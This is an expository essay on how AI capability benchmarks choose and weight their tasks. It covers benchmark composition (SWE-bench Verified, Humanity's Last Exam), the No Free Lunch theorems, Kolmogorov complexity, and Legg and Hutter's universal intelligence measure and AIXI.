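# Choosing the Tasks Behind a Measure of Machine Capability

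## What a capability score averages over

A benchmark is a set of test items, such as exam questions or programming jobs, with a method for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, and they usually report the result as a single number, such as 72%, which is an average over the items. Developers cite these scores in their announcements, and safety researchers watch them for early signs of dangerous abilities. The benchmark's designers choose which items to include and how much each one counts, and two reasonable designers can make different choices that rank the same systems in opposite orders.

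Designers of human intelligence tests had to decide how to weight performance in different areas long before there were language models (AI systems trained to produce text). *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviews a century of those tests before defining intelligence for machines, and calls this question of weighting fundamental. Since then, some researchers have taken their tasks from mathematics, in principle including every problem that a computer can pose, and given the simple ones the most weight. Others take tasks from human life, using either paid work or the abilities that psychologists test. The two groups disagree about a great deal, but both compute a weighted sum of performance across tasks.

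### The sum

A task here is a problem or environment together with a rule that scores a system's performance in it. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) uses mazes as the example. One maze with a certain width, height and wall layout, plus a rule such as "one point for reaching the exit within the time limit", makes one task. (Burden calls the single maze an instance and uses "task" for maze-solving as a whole.) The task population is all the mazes the score is meant to cover. The task distribution gives each maze a weight based on how often it turns up or how much it matters to the evaluator, and the weights add up to one or less. An evaluator who cares only about solvable mazes gives the rest a weight of zero.

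Many systems act partly at random, so the same system may solve a maze on one attempt and fail on the next. Performance on a task therefore means the average result over repeated attempts. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, puts the pieces together in one line:

Ψ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every task μ in M

Here π is the system, M is the task population and p(μ) is the weight of task μ. R(π, μ) is the system's result on that task, between 0 and 1, and the E in front of it means "on average". The system's expected performance is its average result on each task, multiplied by the task's weight and summed over all tasks.

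The performance rule, which turns behaviour into R, can change a score substantially by itself. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from public software projects. A model has to repair the code, and automated tests check the repair. The model works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools for opening, searching and editing files. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 33% of the items with their own scaffold, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different one. Both results used the same weights and bug reports, so a performance rule that doesn't specify the scaffold leaves much of the score undetermined.

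### Weights that come from collecting

Most benchmarks don't state any weights. The score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items, which is still a weighted sum, with a weight of 1/n on each of n items. Each subject's weight is therefore its share of the items. If 300 of 1,000 questions concern chemistry, chemistry has a weight of 30%, whether or not anyone thought it made up 30% of what the test was for.

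*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Its headline result is plain accuracy over all of them, so a subject's weight depends on how many questions it has. Nearly 1,000 experts sent in questions, drawn partly by a prize pool of $500,000, and the organisers wanted an emphasis on mathematics. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning in language models, reports that 976 of the 2,158 questions without images are mathematics, or 45%, against 10% for biology and medicine. On those 2,158 questions, a system that answered every mathematics question correctly and failed at everything else would score 45%, while one that did the same with biology and medicine would score 10%.

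The same exam also has a less visible weighting. Before sending a question to human reviewers, the organisers tried it on leading models of the time and rejected it if the models could answer it. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, from which about 13,000 questions went forward. Anything those models could already do therefore has a weight close to zero, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low early scores were partly a product of this design. The filter is reasonable for an exam meant to separate strong systems from stronger ones, but it makes the percentage a poor guide to how much academic knowledge a system has overall.

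Nobody seems to have chosen how much each kind of task counts in SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain found that one project, the web framework Django, supplies nearly half the items, and that five of the twelve projects supply over 80%. Most of the jobs are also short. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the fixes and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Only three of the 500 items looked like more than four hours' work, so jobs of that length count for 0.6% of a score that a reader might take as a measure of software engineering. The method of collection explains much of this, since the builders kept only accepted fixes that came with new tests, and such fixes tend to be small and self-contained. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.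 The group runs only the 484 items that it has validated on its own machines, so the other sixteen don't count toward its score.

A benchmark's weight can even depend on how its questions are grouped. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits one statistical model to the average scores from many benchmarks. If someone split one of those benchmarks arbitrarily into two halves of similar difficulty and entered them separately, its weight would in effect double, even though the questions and answers stayed the same.

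### One pair of models, two winners

How much does any of this matter? Suppose that two models take a test of coding and a test of legal writing, with these results:

| | Coding | Legal writing | Average, equal weights | Average, 70% coding and 30% legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 75 |
| Model B | 60 | 80 | 70 | 66 |

With equal weights, B wins by five points. With 70% of the weight on coding, A wins by nine. If coding has weight w and legal writing has 1 − w, A scores 90w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 50w, and B scores 60w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 20w. The scores are equal when 70w = 40, so A leads only when coding has more than 4/7 of the weight, or about 57%.

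If a 100-item benchmark happens to contain 57 coding items and 43 legal ones, B leads A by 68.6 to 68.5. Replacing one legal item with a coding item would put A ahead by 69.0 to 68.4. This reversal is possible only because each model is better at one of the subjects. If A were better at both, no weighting could put B ahead.

The same thing happens when tasks differ in difficulty rather than subject. Hernández-Orallo points out that one system can score higher than another when difficulty levels 1 to 10 count equally, but lower when the range extends to 20, because the second system does better on the harder tasks this adds.

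Real rankings are often steadier than this invented pair. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models that analyse DNA, has 100 tasks in several biological categories of different sizes, including one with 30 tasks and another with 22. It scored 40 models twice, first averaging over all tasks equally, and then averaging within each category before averaging across categories, so that each category had equal weight. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.988, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. The top five models were the same both times, though two of them swapped places. So a moderate change of weights may change the ranking very little when models that are good at one kind of task are mostly good at the others. This depends on the particular models and tasks, so somebody has to check it each time.

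### Programs as descriptions

All the weights so far came from people, based on which tasks they had to hand, thought important or paid for. One line of research tries to get weights from another source. It also has to cover every task a computer could run, a population nobody could collect. Legg and Hutter (2007) note in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* that these tasks can't be weighted equally, because there are infinitely many of them. Any equal weight above zero would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero, so some tasks have to count for more than others. The usual proposal is to favour tasks with short descriptions, using an exact definition of "short description" from algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics.

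The definition starts from the Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape of cells and a finite list of rules for reading, writing and moving along it. Each Turing machine does one job, but a universal Turing machine can simulate any other machine when given that machine's number and an input for it. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, shows how to build one. For most purposes, a universal machine can be pictured as a general programming language such as Python.

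Fix one universal machine U and call it the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of zeros and ones, x, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

Legg and Hutter illustrate K, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, with a string of a trillion zeros. A short program can print it by repeating "0" a trillion times, and the count takes only 40 binary digits to write. A long string of coin tosses has no pattern to exploit, so the program has to contain more or less the whole string, and K is about as large as the string is long.

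Nearly all strings are patternless, as counting shows. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. A task that a computer can run is also a program, and a program can be written as a string, so tasks have a Kolmogorov complexity too.

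In the version of K that most of the theory uses, every program must mark its own end, so no valid program is the beginning of a longer one. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have this property. If each codeword of length ℓ has weight 2 to the power −ℓ, the weights sum to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. By Kraft's inequality, the sum for any such set is at most 1, even if the set is infinite. The quantities 2 to the power −K can therefore serve as a task distribution over infinitely many tasks, as they do in universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's own measure.

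No program can compute K for every string. Trying all programs in order of length until one prints x fails because some programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance (this is the halting problem). Bédard gives the proof that no other method can succeed either. Suppose someone had a program for computing K, and put it inside a larger program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. If the larger program, including the number one million, takes 5,000 bits (an illustrative figure), then a 5,000-bit program has printed a string that, by assumption, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. The contradiction arises whatever the size of the K-computing part, because one can always raise the million.

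*A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains that we can still approximate K from above. We run more and more programs for longer and longer, and keep the shortest that has printed x so far. The length of the shortest program found never increases and eventually reaches K, but there is no general way to tell when it has.

K also depends on the reference machine, since a string may have a shorter program in Python than in the older language LISP. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Write a Python interpreter in LISP, and suppose that it takes c bits. Any Python program then runs in LISP with the interpreter in front, so the shortest LISP program for x is at most c bits longer than the shortest Python program. The same trick works in the other direction with a LISP interpreter. For any two reference machines of this kind, U and V, there is thus a constant c for which

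|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x

and c does not depend on x, because the interpreter does not.

Kolmogorov, quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), expected the estimates from reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that one could speak of the complexity of *War and Peace* almost without ambiguity. The theorem itself sets no upper limit on the constant c, as *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) stresses. A difference of a few hundred bits is negligible for a long novel, but it can far exceed the complexity of an object whose shortest program has thirty bits.

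### What a score's designer has to settle

Anyone who builds a capability score has to choose a population of tasks and a way to weight them, even if they choose by habit. The population might be all computable environments, all paid remote work, or all the bugs in twelve Python projects. The weights might come from description length, from wages or hours worked, or just from how many items of each kind someone managed to gather.

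Tasks also vary in difficulty, meaning how much they demand of a solver, which is different from how long their descriptions are. Burden observes that a system scoring 80% on a test is probably better than one scoring 50%, but that both may be poor if the items were trivially easy. We can't tell whether they are from the percentages without some measure of difficulty. And since no one can run a system on a whole population of tasks, its score has to be estimated from a finite sample, which introduces some sampling error.

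The last choice is how to combine the results into one figure. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in which coding systems try to make software run faster, uses a harmonic mean instead of an ordinary average. It averages the reciprocals of the results, then takes the reciprocal of that average. The reciprocal of a tiny number is huge, so the worst results dominate. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) measured this effect. In one submission, from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, a single task with a result of 0.00134 added about 746 to the sum of reciprocals, where a task with a result of 1 adds 1. That task made up 33.6% of the score's weight, compared with 0.2% in an ordinary average. Across the submissions compared, the ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8%. A designer may well want to give bad failures this much weight, but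 a handful of tasks can then decide which of two systems ranks higher, even if they do about equally well on the rest.

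## Why no choice of tasks is neutral

An evaluator who doesn't want to favour any kind of task can't give them all equal weight if the list is infinite, as Legg and Hutter note. The evaluator could instead weight the first n tasks equally and let n grow, but the score can then depend on the order of the list, which acts as a weighting. For example, if a system solves only the even-numbered tasks, its score approaches 1/2. If the same tasks are reordered so that two odd-numbered ones come before each even-numbered one, its score approaches 1/3.

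If the weights on an infinite list of tasks add up to one or less, they must shrink towards zero, so nearly all the weight falls on a finite number of tasks. For example, if the first task has a weight of 1/2 and each later task has half the weight of the one before, the first ten hold 99.9% of the total. Hibbard (2008) makes this point about universal intelligence in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*. A finite number of environments determine almost all of the score, whichever reference machine one uses.

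Equal weights are possible for a finite list of tasks. But if the list contains every logically possible task of some kind, equal weights can give every system the same overall score.

### Eight ways to label three points

Three points, each labelled 0 or 1, can be labelled in eight ways, from 000 to 111. A learning rule is given the first two labels and predicts the third. If the first two are 00, the full labelling may be 000 or 001. The rule must make the same prediction in both cases, so it is right in one and wrong in the other. The same goes for 01, 10 and 11, so every rule is right in exactly four of the eight cases.

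Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a similar case. Someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier days. There are 128 possible prediction rules and eight possible histories. Each rule is right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and on no days in one history. Every rule therefore has the same distribution of results, so using a median or a pass mark instead of the average wouldn't separate them either.

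The same is true of larger problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a general version for any finite set of points and labels. With ten possible labels and equal weight on every possible labelling, every algorithm gets 90% of the unseen points wrong on average. More training data doesn't help, so an algorithm that has seen 999,999 labels out of a million still has a 90% chance of getting the last one wrong.

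### The No Free Lunch theorem

Results of this kind are known as No Free Lunch theorems. The version that Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved is about search, where an algorithm tries one point after another to find where a function is highest or lowest. Let X be a finite set of points and Y a finite set of values, so that there are |Y| to the power |X| possible functions f. After m tries, an algorithm a has found a sequence of values d. For any two algorithms and any such sequence,

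Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over every possible function f

Averaged over all functions, two search algorithms get the same score on any measure computed from the values they find. If the aim is to find the highest point, for example, an algorithm that always climbs does no better on average than one that always descends.

The theorem has several conditions. The numbers of points and values must be finite, and every function must have equal weight. Only distinct points count as tries, so revisiting a point does not count against an algorithm. The score can depend only on the values found, not on computing time.

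*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that no-free-lunch theorems do not hold for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases. This gives someone testing software little reason to set the theorems aside, because, as Wolpert and Macready point out, digital computers handle only finitely many values.

The condition on weights can be looser. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a sharper theorem: all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of equally weighted functions exactly when the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling the values of any function in the set among its points always gives a function in the set. For example, suppose one of three boxes contains a prize. If all three arrangements are equally likely, every order of opening the boxes does equally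 well on average. If the prize is never in the third box, it is better to open that box last.

Sets with this property are rare. For functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets have it, and with four points, 31 of 65,535 do. Igel and Toussaint add that the classes of problems that people meet in practice are unlikely to have it.

### Agents that act

Universal intelligence scores agents that take actions and collect rewards rather than label points. Hibbard proved that every agent gets the same score in a finite version of it if no environment ever returns to an earlier state. Each environment in this version is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and a table giving the next state, the observation and the reward for each action in each state. Machines with the same number of states have equal weight, though larger machines may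 count for more or less than smaller ones. Every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards, so if those are 0, 0.5 and 1, the best planner and an agent acting at random both score 0.5.

The proof pairs each machine that gives a reward of 0 for a certain action in a certain state with another machine in the collection that is identical except that it gives a reward of 1 there. The agent behaves the same way in both until it takes that action. Because the state never recurs, the agent can't use what it learns about that reward.

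A small example shows how much the condition matters. Two levers each pay either 0 or 1, which makes four possible machines, all with equal weight, and the agent gets two pulls. An agent that stays with a lever that paid and leaves one that didn't earns 5/8 per pull on average. One that always pulls the left lever earns 4/8, and one that leaves a lever that paid and stays with one that didn't earns 3/8. The agents' averages differ because the second pull is at the same pair of levers as the first. If the second pull were at a new pair, all three agents would average 4/8.

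Hibbard defends the condition on physical grounds. By the second law of thermodynamics, the universe as a whole never returns exactly to an earlier state. But a lever can work the same way twice, and Hibbard grants that people predict the world by noticing how the present resembles the past. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

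The word "equal" is also ambiguous, because machines with different internal states can behave identically. Hibbard counts machines equally, which gives extra weight to any behaviour that many machines share. Counting behaviours equally would give different weights.

### The objection that real tasks have structure

Critics reply that these averages do not describe the world we live in. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the sky has been blue for a thousand years, yet if every possible sequence of colours has equal weight, it is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind the theorems misguided and says it seems absurd for any real situation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that equal weights amount to assuming that nothing can be learned, which would make it unsurprising that all learners perform equally well.

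In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested how far real data differ from random data. Random labels can almost never be compressed. They trained neural networks to predict the labels in real datasets, then used the predictions to store those labels in fewer bits. For most of the datasets, the total size, including the network and the decoding program, was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly.

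The networks also seem to favour simple patterns well outside the field they were designed for. A type of network built for images did well on tables of data about airline delays and clicks after researchers rearranged the figures as pixels. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random settings, produced simple sequences more often than chance would.

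Goldblum and colleagues also prove a No Free Lunch theorem of their own, which shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose that n examples have random labels from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has a prediction loss, in nats per label, of at least

ln C − (ln 2 / n) · (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c)

where c is a constant. Guessing has a loss of ln C. A classifier can do better only by having a long program of its own, in effect by storing some of the labels, and this advantage fades as n grows. On compressible data the limit doesn't apply, so the researchers conclude that the theorems should play no part in debates about how to build models.

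This is good evidence that equal weights don't describe the data people work with. It helps less in choosing weights, because people had already thought these datasets worth collecting, and we can't work out how much each should count from the fact that they all compress.

### Structure is also a weighting

Wolpert and Macready anticipated the objection that real problems have structure. They agree, but argue that this gives no reason to prefer one algorithm to another unless one knows what the structure is.

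Suppose that, of the eight ways to label the three points, 000 and 111 have a weight of 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each. Compare two rules that both predict 0 for the third label when the first two differ. When the first two agree, one rule predicts the same label again and the other predicts a change. The first rule is right 2/3 of the time and the second 1/3. If 001 and 110 have the larger weights instead, the world is just as structured, but two matching labels are usually followed by a different one, so the two scores swap.

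Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, shows that all algorithms also tie when we average over every possible way of weighting the problems. One example is cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever algorithm does best on data held back from training. Choosing the one that does worst is equally good unless we assume something about which problems are likely. Wolpert doubts that any scientist would choose that way, but says nobody has managed to write down the assumption that would justify choosing the best.

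Lattimore and Hutter weight problems by the lengths of the programs that generate them, so that simpler problems count for more, and prove that some algorithm then beats chance. Their proof uses an algorithm that predicts more 1s after seeing only 1s. The labelling that is all 1s has a short program, so its weight stays above a fixed level however many points there are. Labellings that begin with the same long run of 1s and then break it have weights that shrink towards zero. The algorithm therefore beats chance, though perhaps by very little, and Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

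They regard this bias as universal, because it doesn't favour one class of structured problems over another. Wolpert answers that they have assumed a particular weighting and found that algorithms differ under it, which is consistent with the theorems. Wolpert is right about the logic. To justify their weighting, they need reasons to expect simplicity and a reasonable reference machine, since Hibbard shows that someone could construct one that makes almost the whole score depend on a single environment.

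Sterkenburg and Grünwald think critics concede too much by trying to prove that the world is structured. They argue that equal weighting is also an assumption, so those who use it should have to justify it, and that it isn't clear what a probability distribution over all learning situations would mean. They keep a weaker claim that needs no weights. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. A philosopher can stop there and refuse to weight situations at all, but anyone who publishes an average has used some weights and can fairly be asked to defend them.

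The theorems also come up in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) cite No Free Lunch as a reason why no definition that covers everything computable is feasible, including Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. The theorem doesn't rule out universal intelligence, because that definition gives simple tasks more weight. They also argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This argument assumes that each task needs its own share of energy. The image network that handled airline delays suggests that one learning method can serve many tasks.

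Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, argued publicly about this with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the tasks it learns from, but said that brains are still extremely general.

### The relativity of AGI

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds the dependence on tasks into the definition. The paper, from January 2026, treats AGI as a relation, AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T the task population, μ the task distribution, Π the performance rule and B a budget of computing time and other resources. A system has to satisfy nine axioms. Five concern breadth, adapting to a new task, transferring experience between tasks, combining skills, and robustness to small changes. The other four cover pursuing goals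 independently, using tools, judging its own chances of success and obeying constraints. The breadth axiom reads

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, for a task τ drawn from μ

With θ = 0.7 and δ = 0.05, the system must score at least 0.7 on tasks that carry at least 95% of the weight.

Majumdar's main theorem is that a system can count as AGI under one task distribution and not under another. The proof takes a task the system does well on and one it does worse on, puts all the weight on each in turn, and sets the pass marks between the two results. It assumes that the system doesn't perform equally well on everything, that any distribution is allowed (even one with a single task), and that the pass marks can be chosen to fit the results. This is enough for breadth but not for the transfer axiom, which requires earlier experience to improve the system's results by some margin. Moving a pass mark can't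 guarantee any improvement.

In a further theorem, Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes to the weights can make a system fail, but the proof requires a shift larger than the tolerated failure rate δ. If δ is 5% and the system currently fails on tasks with 1% of the weight, about 4% of the total weight would have to move onto a task it fails before it lost its status. An arbitrarily small shift is enough only for a system already on the borderline.

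Majumdar also shows that, over a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest expected performance under any task distribution equals its performance on its worst single task. A system must therefore reach 80% on every task to reach 80% under every possible weighting. Similarly, one system can match or beat another under every weighting only if it does at least as well on each task. Under the conditions of the No Free Lunch theorem, all systems have the same total performance over all logically possible tasks, so a system that does better than another on one task must do worse on some other task. On a shorter list, one system can be better at every task, but whether it is depends on which tasks someone chose to include.

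## Weighting tasks by simplicity

Universal intelligence is a measure that gives simpler tasks more weight. It starts from an informal definition of intelligence that Legg and Hutter drew from the work of psychologists: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this definition into a formula in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) and defended it at greater length the following year.

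### Agents, environments and rewards

The agent is the system under test, which may be a program, an animal or a person. The environment is whatever the agent has to deal with, from a game of noughts and crosses to a whole world. They take turns. The environment provides an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The reward takes the place of instructions. A trainer can't explain a trick to a dog in words, so the trainer gives it a treat for the right behaviour and the dog works out what to do from that.

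Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a guessing game. The player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. The guess is the action and the fallen coins are the observation. The reward is $1 for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess 1, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

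In the formal version, the agent's policy π gives a probability for each possible action, based on everything that has happened so far. The environment μ likewise gives a probability for each possible observation and reward. The formalism doesn't depend on how either one works internally.

Rewards arrive over time, so the definition also has to specify how much early rewards count relative to later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step. Another spends 80 steps exploring, earning 0.2 per step, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the first leads by 90 to 36, but the second draws level after 640 steps and leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Researchers usually multiply each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, though, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need longer plans.

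Legg and Hutter didn't want their measure to depend on a setting of this kind. They admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, and define the agent's result as its average total reward:

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards. One may give a reward of up to 1/2 on the first step, 1/4 on the second and so on, which makes the agent's first actions the most important. Another may give no reward until the millionth step.

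The environments must also be computable, meaning that some program can calculate their probabilities. Coin tossing qualifies, because a program can give the chance of heads even though it can't predict the toss. Without this condition, the population would include environments that nobody could describe finitely or run on a computer. Legg and Hutter argue that the condition is not very restrictive, since all known laws of physics satisfy it. Hibbard would allow only finite-state machines, on the grounds that the physical universe holds at most about 10⁹⁰ bits.

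### The argument from Occam's razor

Legg and Hutter justify their weights from the agent's point of view. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and many environments could have produced what it has seen. The usual advice then is to follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data.

Intelligence tests already reward people for following this advice. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, because the k-th number is 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its fifth number is 58. It is 2k plus an extra term, 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4), which equals zero for the first four numbers and 48 for the fifth. Changing the 2 at the front of that term can produce any fifth number. The test's designers mark 10 as correct because it follows from the simplest rule.

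Occam's razor can fail in a particular case. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player gets the note for a "yes" and loses it for a "no". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is saying "yes" every time, but the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says it in that round. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that a test should reward the use of the razor on average, even if it sometimes leads to disaster, and that simpler environments should therefore have more weight.

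They measure simplicity by the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ). Each bit of a program has two possible values, so they halve the weight for each extra bit. If someone wrote a program by tossing a coin for every bit, 2 to the power −K would be the chance of producing the environment's shortest program. The universal intelligence of an agent with policy π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

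where E is the set of all computable environments with capped rewards. By Kraft's inequality the weights add up to one at most, so every agent's score is between 0 and 1.

The argument supports giving simpler tasks more weight better than it supports the exact rate. Dividing the weight by three for each extra bit would also reward Occam's razor on average.

### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist has mastered the most complex one and does badly in the others, while a generalist does well in the two simpler ones.

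| | Weight | Specialist's result | Generalist's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| K = 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| K = 10 | 1/1,024 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.017 | 0.119 |

Under simplicity weighting, the specialist scores 0.0125 + 0.0031 + 0.0010 = 0.0166, and the generalist scores 0.1 + 0.0188 + 0.0001 = 0.1189, about seven times as much. With equal weights, the generalist would lead by only 0.5 to 0.4. The specialist's perfect result in the 10-bit environment adds no more to its score than an improvement of 0.008 in the 3-bit environment would.

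### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter test their formula by checking whether it ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest, apart from agents that try to fail. A basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations ranks higher. 90% of the time it takes the action that looks best, and otherwise it picks one at random.

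The next agent up remembers the last two steps instead of one. This helps in an environment that rewards the agent only for switching between "up" and "down", since the agent has to connect each action with the one before. The highest of the four simple agents also looks two rewards ahead. Legg and Hutter show why this matters with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward at every step, while climbing earns nothing and sliding down earns a larger one. Over two steps, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward will rest.

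This ordering is plausible, but Legg and Hutter argue for it only informally. An agent with a longer memory has a bigger table to fill, so it may learn more slowly in environments where one step of memory is enough. Those environments are often simple and heavily weighted. Hibbard raises the related problem that lucky choices in the first steps of a simple environment may add more to a score than skilful play in a hard one.

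Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores lower than the basic learner because chess is only one environment, and not an especially simple one. If the rules of chess took 1,000 bits to describe (an illustrative figure), perfect play would add about 10^−301 to the score. Legg and Hutter think this low ranking is right. They point out that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

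Legg and Hutter don't know how a person would rank on their measure. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. Legg and Hutter accept that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. If an experiment confirmed this, many readers would probably conclude that something was wrong with the measure.

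Finding the highest possible score is easier with the formula in another form. In their 2006 paper, Legg and Hutter rewrite the sum over all environments as performance in a single mixed environment, ξ:

Υ(π) = V(π, ξ), where ξ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ

We can picture ξ as a lottery. Before the first step, someone draws an environment at random, with the weights as the probabilities, and doesn't tell the agent which one it is. (If the weights add up to less than one, there is also a chance that no environment is drawn and the agent gets no reward.) An agent's universal intelligence is its average reward in this lottery.

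Other weights would also produce a lottery. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under mild conditions, any weighted sum over environments equals performance in one environment, up to a constant factor. For the measure to be any good, that environment can't be fully predictable. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) shows that in any single deterministic environment, a deterministic agent's total can be matched by another agent that ignores all its input and replays the same actions. In the lottery, an agent has to find out which environment it is in before it knows which actions to take.

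The agent with the highest average reward in the lottery is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) explains how it chooses an action. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, and weights each by 2 to the power minus its length. It uses these weights to calculate the average future reward for every possible way of acting until the end of its life, and takes the first step of the best one. After the next observation, it discards any programs that no longer fit and repeats the calculation.

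In the three-environment example, suppose that the first observation rules out the 3-bit environment but is certain to occur in the other two. The 5-bit environment then has 32/33 of the remaining weight, or about 97%. AIXI would act mostly as if it were in the 5-bit environment, while allowing for a small chance of being in the 10-bit one.

AIXI has the highest possible average, but it isn't the best agent in every environment. Hibbard describes an environment that someone could build from a table of AIXI's choices. In it, AIXI earns nothing for the first n steps, while an agent that acts differently earns the full reward. Hutter can still say that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one.

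No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider all possible programs. Researchers have built rough approximations, and Hutter reports that one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg and Hutter, treats AIXI as the theoretical limit of machine intelligence. The paper accepts that a more specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but as the set grows broader, AIXI is bound to overtake that system eventually, provided both have had the same training data.

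### Do simple environments count for too much?

Alexander objects that almost all environments have a Kolmogorov complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The first claim holds because there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ programs of 100 bits or less, but infinitely many environments.

The second half is less certain, and Alexander offers 100 bits only as an example. Each extra bit halves the weight of a single environment but can nearly double the number of environments, so the total weight at each level may fall slowly. Hibbard proved that some finite group of environments determines almost the whole score, but the cut-off could be well above 100 bits, and it depends on the reference machine.

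In the three-environment example, an agent that was perfect in the two simpler environments and scored zero in the third would still get 99.4% of the maximum. An agent that scored 0.65, 1.0 and 1.0 would get 0.113, less than the generalist's 0.119, even though its plain average would be 0.88 and the generalist's 0.5.

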